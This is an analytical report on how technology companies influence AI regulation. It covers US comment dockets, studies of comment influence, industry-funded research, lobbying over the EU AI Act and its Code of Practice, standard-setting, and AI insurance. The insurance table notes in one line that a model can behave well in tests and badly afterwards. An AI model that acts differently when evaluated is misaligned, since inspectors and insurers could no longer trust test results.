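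Comments can also be preparation for a lawsuit. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests sent very large comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for litigation, while individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information. Most proposed rules attract few comments. A speaker at the *Forum on Enhancing Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, hosted by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that studies agency procedure, put the median at about 12 comments per rule and the most common number at zero.

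Agencies can also skip the comment period, for instance by claiming good cause. In *Access Denied*, Minovi and Choiniere (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules from six science agencies in the first half-year of Trump's second term, 182 of which had no comment period. Much federal AI policy consists of guidance and reports. Agencies may ask for comments on these but have no legal duty to answer them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) points out that the government's report on open AI models mentioned the comments the agency had sought but did not show how they had affected the text.

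### Why knowledge can become influence

Suppose an agency wants developers to fix dangerous flaws as fast as they reasonably can. A fix takes 20 days, and the agency would set a limit of 30 if it knew this. But the developers say a fix takes 80 days, and the agency can't check, so it sets a limit of 90. The developers have lengthened the limit by 60 days without changing the agency's goal.

AI is open to this kind of influence because outsiders can't easily produce the facts themselves. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control the data scientists would need to study their products, and also fund much of the research. In 2010, the law professor Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for a different route, in which well-resourced participants submit so much technical material that other groups, and sometimes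 the agency itself, can't keep up.

Officials seem to reward detail. Kinnard (2026) studied comments by members of Congress on rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, proposed between 2010 and 2022. The SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to other members, but it was more responsive to better comments. However, Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, and an agency can cite a comment to reject it.

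### What commenters on AI cite

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in comments on AI. They searched the Federal Register, the government's journal of rules and notices, and kept 40 dockets (agency files on a single proposal or request for information) from ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets held 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed the 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, and then removed duplicates, appendices and unreadable files, leaving 2,664.

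A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the citations. To check it, the researchers marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. About 82% of the citing sentences the model returned were correct, and it found about 90% of those the researchers had marked. Simple rules, such as looking for web addresses ending in .gov, sorted most sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Another model, Claude Opus 5, searched the web for the 2,714 sources the rules couldn't place. The researchers kept its 1,355 confident answers and checked 623 of them, of which 620 were right.

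The software was less reliable at sorting commenters by industry. In a test on 100 organisations, it chose the right industry code for 84, though a wrong code can still put an organisation in the right broad group.

Longer comments cite more sources, so Tran and colleagues compared groups at equal length. Their results amount to this formula:

$$E = 4.01 \times r \times \left(\frac{L}{L_0}\right)^{1.26}$$

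$E$ is the expected number of citations, $L$ is the comment's length in words and $L_0$ is a typical length. $r$ is the group's citation rate relative to that of businesses, so $r = 1$ for a business. At typical length, a business cites about 4 sources and a university about $4.01 \times 2.4 \approx 9.6$. A business would have to write a comment of twice the typical length to cite as many, since $2^{1.26} \approx 2.4$.

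| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Trade association | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

*An asterisk marks a ratio that chance could explain. Each column compares groups with businesses, so the numbers can't be compared across columns as amounts.*

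Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means to information capture. Companies don't supply more cited evidence per page than other groups. But trade associations also speak for companies, and they cite more than three times as many legal sources as the companies do. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and trade associations divide the work. If so, counting only the companies' own comments understates what the industry supplies.

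Comparing comments at equal length also leaves out the volume that worried Wagner. Companies that write longer comments, or send more of them, could still swamp an agency while citing less per page. Citation counts miss what developers know about how their own models behave, which is the knowledge regulators are least able to get elsewhere, because developers have little need to cite anything when they describe it.

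Self-citation was common, but companies were not especially prone to it. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them made about 55% of the self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). The 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Universities' own papers made up 40% of the research they cited, against 16% for businesses, so the figures don't support the statement in Tran and colleagues' discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses did stand out for citing their own preprints, which had not yet gone through peer review. Preprints made up 64% of their citations to their own papers, against 38.5% for universities, though the business figure rests on only 117 citations.

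Tran and colleagues could not determine whether the comments influenced the final rules, because many of the proposals have not become regulation. Their study measures commenting activity and, at most, the supply of evidence to regulators.

### Whether comments change rules

The best-known evidence that business comments influence regulation comes from *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), which analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not, and that business influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage.

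The second result has at least two possible explanations. Agencies may favour positions that more commenters support, or business may do best on rules that get little attention from anyone else, as Culpepper's account of quiet politics implies. Either way, comments from campaign groups could matter on AI even if they rarely win changes themselves, because they would reduce business's share of the comments.

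Alexander Love's 2026 study *Hearing, Not Heeding* covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, many more than the Yackees studied. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that citing a comment helps an agency defend the rule in court while keeping the policy it wanted. If so, the number of times a final rule mentions a company measures the company's access to the agency rather than its influence on the rule.

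The two-thirds figure doesn't measure how often lobbying fails, because some commenters ask the agency to leave a proposal alone, and no change is a success for them. The agency may also have had other reasons for the changes in the remaining third, so that share doesn't measure how often lobbying succeeds.

Agencies are also more likely to accept some kinds of request than others. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to comments on a rule's legal basis but rarely changed policy in response, which fits Love's explanation.

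Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tried to separate the effect of comments from changes that would have happened anyway. They used language models to break 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and matched 70,075 comments to them. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. In Dahl's notation, that gives

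$$M = 0.690 - 0.515 = 0.175$$

if the comments caused the whole difference. They probably didn't. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Rules that attract many comments may simply be rules that agencies revise heavily. Most of the revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on, and obligations with a supporter were about as likely to change as those with an opponent.

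Fan and Yao's data are weaker on who benefits. Many organisations submit their comments as attachments. More than half of all comments to the EPA in those years consisted only of an attachment, but the 70,075 comments studied include only 1,634 recovered from attachments. The researchers also had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. The study is still good evidence that revision alone is a poor sign of influence, but it is weak evidence about companies.

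All of these studies begin with the published proposal, so, like Dür and colleagues' EU study, they miss earlier influence. Holm and Goodwin cite research documenting extensive influence by organised groups before the comment period opens. The same may be true of AI policy in the states. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by state AI committees, concludes that industry appears to have had a more central role than other outside groups in most of them.

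### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane and colleagues used news reports to study industry influence. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. The mechanisms include lobbying, private meetings, funding research, hyping technologies and disregarding existing laws. Two members of the team then read each of 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and evasion of the law. Companies and officials most often argued that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

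The list is useful for knowing what to look for. The count of 249 is much less useful, and Birhane and colleagues write that they do not seek to quantify how much capture occurs. University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* likewise quotes a researcher saying the team can't draw a causal link between attempts at capture and the disenfranchisement of citizens.

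The way the team chose the articles explains much of the count. Twenty-five came from a set of 100 that the team's experts had chosen because they were about regulation and capture. The other 75 came from a Google News search around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained words such as "regulat", "antitrust", "musk" or "openai", then picked the relevant ones by hand and sampled from those.

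| | 25 articles from the experts' collection | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |

Lobbying was more than ten times as common in the articles the experts collected as in the Reuters reports on summits. Neither figure measures how much lobbying took place. The experts picked articles because they were about capture, the Reuters reports tend to describe speeches, and neither set includes private meetings that no journalist heard of.

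The coding also required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had none in common. They then agreed on the final labels, but another team might well settle on different ones. Some of the labels also stretch the word "capture". A company that ignores copyright law may be doing something wrong, but that alone doesn't steer a regulator, so the case would fail Carpenter and Moss's test.

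Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024, before the state laws on frontier developers and the super PACs, so the interviews are now mainly a record of how experts saw the industry then. Interviewees named agenda-setting as a channel of influence that mattered in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in 9. Election spending was not among the leading answers, though by 2026 it had become one of the most visible channels. The interviewer had shown people a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose models at the time.

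### Who pays for the research

Regulators also read academic research, some of it funded by companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that named a company as a funder rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when the data end. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with none.

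These shares are a lower bound because they count only funding that a paper acknowledges. A researcher may also have received a grant from a company the year before or have worked there. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study that counted authors' financial ties instead. It found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with such ties to a large technology company.

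The closest evidence on how such work reaches policymakers concerns social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties in 49% of the articles, but only 20% of all 295 disclosed one. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules would cover.

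Articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention overall, and policy documents cited them more often. They were overrepresented in research on how people share misinformation and underrepresented in research on how platforms work. A regulator who relied on this literature might conclude that the problem lies more with users than with product design. This could happen even if the companies distorted no results and only supported some topics more than others.

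The study can't show that money caused either pattern. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that the extra attention might come from better data, company publicity or the kind of scientist that companies choose. Their measure of ties is also broad, since it includes anyone who had written a paper with a Microsoft employee within the journal's time limit. But when they compared their records with the CVs of journal editors, public sources revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor, so the true share of papers with ties is probably higher than 49%.

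Companies and some of their critics reply that governments have to use industry expertise because there isn't enough of it elsewhere. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators information they couldn't otherwise get. This argument is much stronger for facts about particular models, such as how a system behaved in tests before release, than for general knowledge about AI. In Tran's study, university commenters cited about eight times as many research articles as companies did in comments of the same length, so agencies that ask the public can get plenty of published science from people outside the industry.

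But those university commenters may not all be independent. Tran and colleagues classed them by employer, so a professor with a company grant counts as a university commenter. In the social media study, 21% of all authors had industry ties, but authors with six or more articles in the leading journals almost always did. An agency that looks for the best-known academic to balance a company's views could easily pick someone with industry ties.

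## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union has written its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, in stages. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out developers' obligations. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains how they can comply, and European technical standards should eventually replace it. Companies and campaign groups lobbied at every stage. Many of the drafts and some of the lobbying papers are public, so researchers can compare what companies asked for with the changes between drafts.

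### What outside groups wanted before the Act

In 2020, a year before it proposed the Act, the European Commission asked the public how it should regulate AI. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, used the replies to find out what non-state actors wanted. They started with 1,216 replies and dropped 460 that did not identify the sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. That left 505, about 40% of them from companies and business associations.

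Respondents had rated six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and threats to safety, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They rated six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, on the same scale. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of six answers and used regression to estimate a typical score for each kind of group.

| Respondents | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
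|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses worried less than other groups and supported strict rules less, but they still rated legal requirements above 4 on average. Technology firms scored 4.06 on strict rules and other businesses 4.22, a difference that chance could explain. The gap between businesses and the other groups was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

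These scores show how the groups ranked more reliably than how much they disagreed. Most groups scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences. A company could also easily agree that human oversight is important, because the question did not cover who would check the oversight or what would happen if it failed. The groups differed much more in their written comments. The European arm of the trade association CCIA warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation". PICUM, a group that defends undocumented migrants, wanted a trusted outside body to check whether companies were complying.

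The replies also date from more than two years before ChatGPT, and none of the twelve questions was about general-purpose models. The study is therefore good evidence of groups' initial positions, but it can't show who influenced the rules on those models.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as policing and hiring, and left the rest mostly alone. A general-purpose model is hard to place in this scheme because its customers decide how to use it. In late 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, proposed applying some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, but left the hard questions to the Commission.

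ChatGPT made the issue urgent. In March 2023 the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the bill, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. The Parliament's final position in June was milder. It dropped the automatic high-risk label but would have required developers of "foundation models", the usual term at the time, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of their copyrighted training data.

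The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final text in private. In October they considered a stricter tier for the most capable models, with regular checks by independent auditors. France, Germany and Italy then reportedly came out against any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks.

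Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations has systemic risk.

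### Pressure from American companies

Much of the public evidence about this lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Its conclusions are partisan, but it also publishes documents it gets through freedom of information requests. In *Byte by byte*, written shortly before the final deal, the group argued that large technology companies had largely succeeded in preventing much-needed requirements for foundation models.

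Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October 2023, and 185 of them were with companies and trade associations. The busiest month was March, when the high-risk proposal appeared. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. These records have gaps and measure only access to policymakers.

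The company papers are more useful. Google and Microsoft sent several to national governments during the talks, and the group obtained copies from the Swedish government. Meta sent a 134-page table showing its proposed wording and reasons beside the three institutions' versions of dozens of articles. Researchers can use the papers and minutes to check individual demands against the law.

| Demand in 2022–23 | Company | In the final Act? |
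|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses of AI, not the models | OpenAI, Microsoft | No |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Yes; developers must test their models, but the Act's articles do not require outsiders to do it |
| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Microsoft, Google, Meta | No; developers must publish a summary |
| No reporting of environmental impact | Google, Meta | Partly; developers record energy use, but authorities see it only on request |
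| Cover only the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly; all developers have some duties, and the heaviest fall on the most capable models |
| No special tier for the most advanced models | Google | No |

The companies' biggest success was on independent experts. The US government had also pushed on this point, suggesting in August 2023 that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The companies' clearest defeat was on copyright, where three of the largest wanted the same thing and didn't get it. This defeat is evidence against the claim that the companies dictated the Act.

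Microsoft's papers also illustrate a problem with preference attainment. In March 2023 the company told the Commission to regulate the risks of applications, not the technology. By October 13, a few days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a tier for the most capable models, Microsoft was asking them to focus on those models. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the timing as a sign of inside knowledge, and it probably is. Microsoft got most of what it wanted if a researcher uses the October paper as its ideal point, but lost if the researcher uses the March position. Companies adjust their demands to what they can get, so late papers make them look more successful than they were.

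### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

After the deal, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gave most of the credit to two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, whose lobbying it said "tipped the scales". Mistral was only months old and had 22 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. O had called for more regulation as a minister in 2022, but in 2023 he helped launch an open letter from 150 companies against the Parliament's version of the Act. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government.

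President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote in a post afterwards that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next. The post is direct evidence of influence, but Polu had an interest in seeing himself as influential, and he did not work for Mistral.

Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at a retreat in August. LobbyControl, a German campaign group, obtained papers showing that the company wanted the law to cover applications but not models. The German government later took the same position.

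The timing suggests that the start-ups did more than the American companies to change national positions. OpenAI was already making the argument about applications before it released ChatGPT, yet the Council still voted in late 2022 to extend duties to general-purpose systems. France and Germany hardened their resistance only after they had start-ups of their own to protect. But OpenAI and Microsoft had made the same argument as Aleph Alpha, so a match between Aleph Alpha's papers and Germany's position can't show who persuaded the government.

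The governments also had reasons of their own. In April 2023, before the meetings with Aleph Alpha in that count, an internal memo in the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because the press was covering it so widely. The economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI there. The start-ups may therefore have mattered mostly because they existed, a form of structural power that would have worked even if Andrulis had never attended the retreat.

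Access to these governments was valuable because France, Germany and Italy have almost half of the EU's population, so under the Council's voting rules they could block a law with any fourth government. They could also accept having no Act more easily than the Parliament could, since the European elections were approaching and the whole Act might have fallen with the disputed articles.

Even so, the final Act imposed duties on models, with the heaviest reserved for those above a threshold. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above it at the time, so neither start-up faced the heaviest duties. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis credited "a lot of work" for improvements at the end. However, Microsoft's October position would have produced a similar threshold, so the threshold alone doesn't show which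 company had the influence.

Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the talks, reported that lobbying by the large American companies seemed to fade towards the end, as Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million, and Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front. The deal is weak evidence of that, because two companies that want the same law don't need to coordinate, and one can stop spending money on lobbying when the other is winning.

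The evidence suggests most strongly that the French and German governments weakened the rules on general-purpose models, and that the start-ups probably strengthened a view ministers already leaned towards. Comparing French and German drafts from before and after the meetings would help show how much the start-ups influenced ministers.

### Drafting the Code

The Act sets out developers' duties in general terms. For example, developers must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the Act does not specify how often or who should check. The Code of Practice fills in these details. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 experts to write the Code and to serve as chairs and vice-chairs of its four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Rishi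 Bommasani, who also worked on California's report on frontier AI.

Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The chairs received 427 submissions before they started drafting, 354 comments on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also held workshops for developers, and met national officials and members of the Parliament.

Companies also lobbied national governments, because the governments' representatives on the AI Board help decide whether the Code is adequate. Germany's lobby register publishes many of the papers that lobbyists send to ministries. Microsoft's entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), includes a two-page paper sent to the economy ministry on February 10, 2025. Google's entry, Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von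 internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), includes one sent to the finance ministry a week later. Google had also sent the economy ministry a 102-page document on January 15, the day the chairs stopped taking comments on the second draft.

Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* both criticize the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024). Five of their demands are specific enough to compare with that draft and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025).

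| Demand | Second draft | Third draft | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed share of engineering hours for safety tests (Microsoft) | For the highest risks, 75% of the share in the largest non-safety project | No performance indicators | Yes |
| No "non-restrictive" access for outside researchers (Microsoft) | "Secure and non-restrictive access" to released models | Access through an ordinary software interface, but also to versions without some safeguards | Partly |
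| No fixed six-monthly assessments or reports (both) | Assessments every six months | Every 12 months, or sooner after a material change | Partly |
| Delete two copyright measures (Microsoft) | Check datasets from third parties; ensure lawful access to training material | Make reasonable efforts to learn how others collected a dataset; do not bypass paywalls | Partly |
| No mandatory outside risk assessment (Google) | Only if the developer can't show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise | For every systemic risk identified, unless the model is about as safe as one already on sale | No |

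If a partly met demand counts as half, the companies got 2.5 of their 5 demands, or 50%. But the demands were not equally important. If outside assessment counts as much as the other four together, the score falls to 2.5 out of 8, or 31%. The score also leaves out everything in the drafts that the companies had no reason to mention.

The chairs explained most of their changes in notes to the text, which are unusually good evidence for process tracing. On the six-monthly assessments, they wrote that many stakeholders, "in particular providers", had complained of paperwork without a matching gain in safety, and that providers strongly preferred assessments after material changes rather than at set intervals. The third draft largely adopted this approach, so developers very probably influenced that rule. The notes don't show whether the papers sent to German ministries contributed. Companies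 could send the same complaints directly to the chairs, and probably did.

The chairs' notes on the second draft show that developers feared outside assessment would become a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which they couldn't release a model until an outsider had approved it. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. In response, the chairs limited outside assessment to particular cases, promised that developers could disagree with the findings, and let them use their own staff if they couldn't find a qualified outside assessor.

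In the third draft, the chairs narrowed the exceptions. A developer could skip outside assessment if its model was similarly safe to one that had already gone through the Code's process or was on sale before May 2025. But one condition for similarity was that the new model score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. A developer's most advanced model would rarely meet that condition, so it would usually need outside assessment.

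The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the change because it made it harder for developers to exempt themselves. Industry groups disliked it for the same reason and, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*, complained of "burdensome" external risk assessments. When both sides agree on the direction of a change, a researcher can be fairly confident about who gained from it. Developers still won some concessions, including a delay until November 2025 and the right to turn away assessors who wouldn't protect trade secrets.

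Some changes went against the developers. For example, the chairs extended the time for which developers must keep records of serious incidents from 12 months to 36, after participants called 12 too short. But the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft was much weaker than the first, with a narrower range of risks and less protection for whistleblowers. The third draft could therefore have been better for campaigners than the second but worse than the first.

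The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 12-month interval and restores a check dropped from the third draft's assessments. At least once a year, a developer must list any cases in which it broke its own safety framework and explain why. The final Code also still includes independent external evaluation. A researcher who stopped at the third draft would have credited the companies with a victory on self-checks that the final text reversed.

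### The charge of privileged access

In spring 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies of lobbying to weaken the Code. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, the two groups concluded that the companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process".

The drafts partly support this. They list the developers' workshops separately from the working group meetings, so developers had a channel that most participants lacked. The chairs also cite developers' concerns in their notes as a reason for particular changes. But the notes can't show what the companies said in the workshops, or whether the same objections would have failed if made in writing.

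The Commission answered that independent experts wrote the Code. The chairs said that the AI Office had chosen them partly because they had no financial interests in the outcome. Having no financial interests is a better answer to a charge of bribery than to one of unequal access, since an independent drafter who hears more from one side may still end up closer to that side. The stronger defence is that rule-writers need developers' knowledge, and the Act allows the AI Office to invite developers to help write the Code.

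The Code is also voluntary, which gave the largest developers some bargaining power, because the chairs knew that a Code none of them signed would be nearly useless. A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, so its alternative is to work out its own method of compliance and defend it to the AI Office.

Several large developers chose to sign the Code. PPC Land's *Google commits to EU AI Code amid compliance concerns* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters, and xAI also agreed to adhere, with reservations. In a statement quoted in Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Google said that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than where it began". The German industry association Bitkom (2025) also found the Code simpler and closer to the wording of the law than the early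 drafts. These industry judgements of how the text changed agree with the comparison of the drafts.

Meta refused to sign the Code. *Google says it will sign EU's AI code of practice* (Iyer, 2025) quotes the company calling the EU's approach "overreach" and saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The refusal is evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole wrote the Code. It also shows that a threat not to sign was believable, which may have helped the companies that did sign. A company that planned to sign all along had good reason not to say so while the chairs were still editing the text.

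Nobody outside the process knows how many concessions the chairs made to get signatures. Their correspondence with developers between March and July 2025 would be the best place to look, especially for requests in which developers warned that they might not sign.

### Technical standards

The chairs said the Code could serve as a bridge until the EU adopts a formal standard. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021 to write such standards for AI. The national standards bodies of their member countries nominate experts, who draft texts in working groups and try to reach consensus. The national bodies then vote on the finished standard. European consumer groups and trade unions can take part in the discussions but have no vote.

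If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The committee's first task was to write standards for high-risk systems, including how to manage risks and measure accuracy. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the people who write the standard have a large say in what that means in practice. Few voters will ever hear of the committee, so its work is what Culpepper calls quiet politics.

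*Byte by byte*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes an anonymous participant in technology standard-setting who said that AI standards were "so captured" that they could not reflect the spirit of the Act. The participant said that the work takes hours every week, more than most campaign groups can spare, and that large technology companies often supply the editor or the main reviewer. Consultants can also join without revealing their clients, and a company might have one employee in a group and "six or seven consultants". The account is specific and plausible, but it comes from one unnamed person selected by a campaign group, and confidentiality rules make it hard to confirm or correct.

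If the account is right, counting members by employer will understate the technology companies' share. Suppose a committee has 100 experts, of whom 30 work for technology companies, 20 are consultants and 50 come from universities, public bodies and other organisations. Counting only employees puts the companies' share at 30%, and adding all the consultants raises it to 50%. The true figure is in between, and nobody can narrow the range until consultants disclose their clients, so researchers should report both figures.

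Even an accurate headcount would be a poor measure of influence, because the members do not vote as individuals. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national delegations, which may help it more than sending the same number of people to one. Editors also have more influence than ordinary members because they decide which comments to work into the text. Successive drafts and the written comments on them would be much better evidence. Researchers could check whose wording survived, as they would with the drafts of the Code.

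Delaying rules is another way to influence them, and it is even harder to trace. The standards for high-risk systems were running late, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the high-risk duties due in August 2026 until standards and other guidance were ready. The duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission did not propose a similar delay for the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

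Linking a law's start date to unfinished standards can give the people who write them a reason to delay. A company that wanted more time could get it by raising objections in a working group, without persuading any legislators. The committee's lateness doesn't prove that any company did this, since the subject is new and the experts do the work alongside their jobs. A better test would be to compare the working groups. Deliberate delay would be a reasonable explanation if drafts moved more slowly where companies had the most to lose from the duty in question, and those companies' experts had filed most of the late objections.

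## Insurers, auditors and certifiers

Technical standards change what companies do only if someone checks whether the companies follow them. Insurers have a financial reason to check, because they pay when something goes wrong. Auditors and certifiers check because a law requires it, or because a customer or the company itself asks them to.

### How an insurer can change behaviour

An insurer can exclude a risk, charge more to cover it, set conditions on the policy, inspect the customer, and decide which claims to pay. Each of these requires something that is often missing for AI.

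| Step | Effect on the customer | What the insurer needs | Problem with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or exclude | Bears the loss itself, so has a reason to avoid the risk | A clear line around the risk | Policies define AI differently, and ordinary software now contains it |
| Price | Pays less if it is safer | Records of past losses | Few claims so far, and models change within months |
| Set conditions | Must take precautions to get cover | Knowledge of which precautions work | Little evidence about which ones prevent which failures |
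| Inspect | Can't merely say that it is careful | Access, and visible signs of danger | A model can behave well in tests and badly afterwards |
| Pay claims | Pays more next year if it was careless | Clear law on who is liable | Developer, deployer and user can each blame the others |

If a company's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, the insurer has to charge at least $200,000 a year to break even. Better testing would cost the company $60,000 and halve the risk. If the insurer can see the testing and cuts the premium by $100,000, the company will pay for the testing. If the insurer can't tell tested agents from untested ones, the premium stays the same, and a fully insured company saves nothing by testing. Because of this problem, which economists call moral hazard, badly designed insurance can make a company less careful than it would be with no insurance.

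Insurers also need to avoid losses that all happen at once. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance each year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and a flaw in it would affect them all together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, which few insurers could survive. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI site, gives the example of 2008, when insurers lost heavily on mortgage products they had guaranteed but couldn't properly assess, and some needed bailouts.

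### Exclusions and specialist cover in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover harm that a business causes to others. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes their scope. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a company's products and finished work. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion, which applies to any use of AI "by any person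 or entity".

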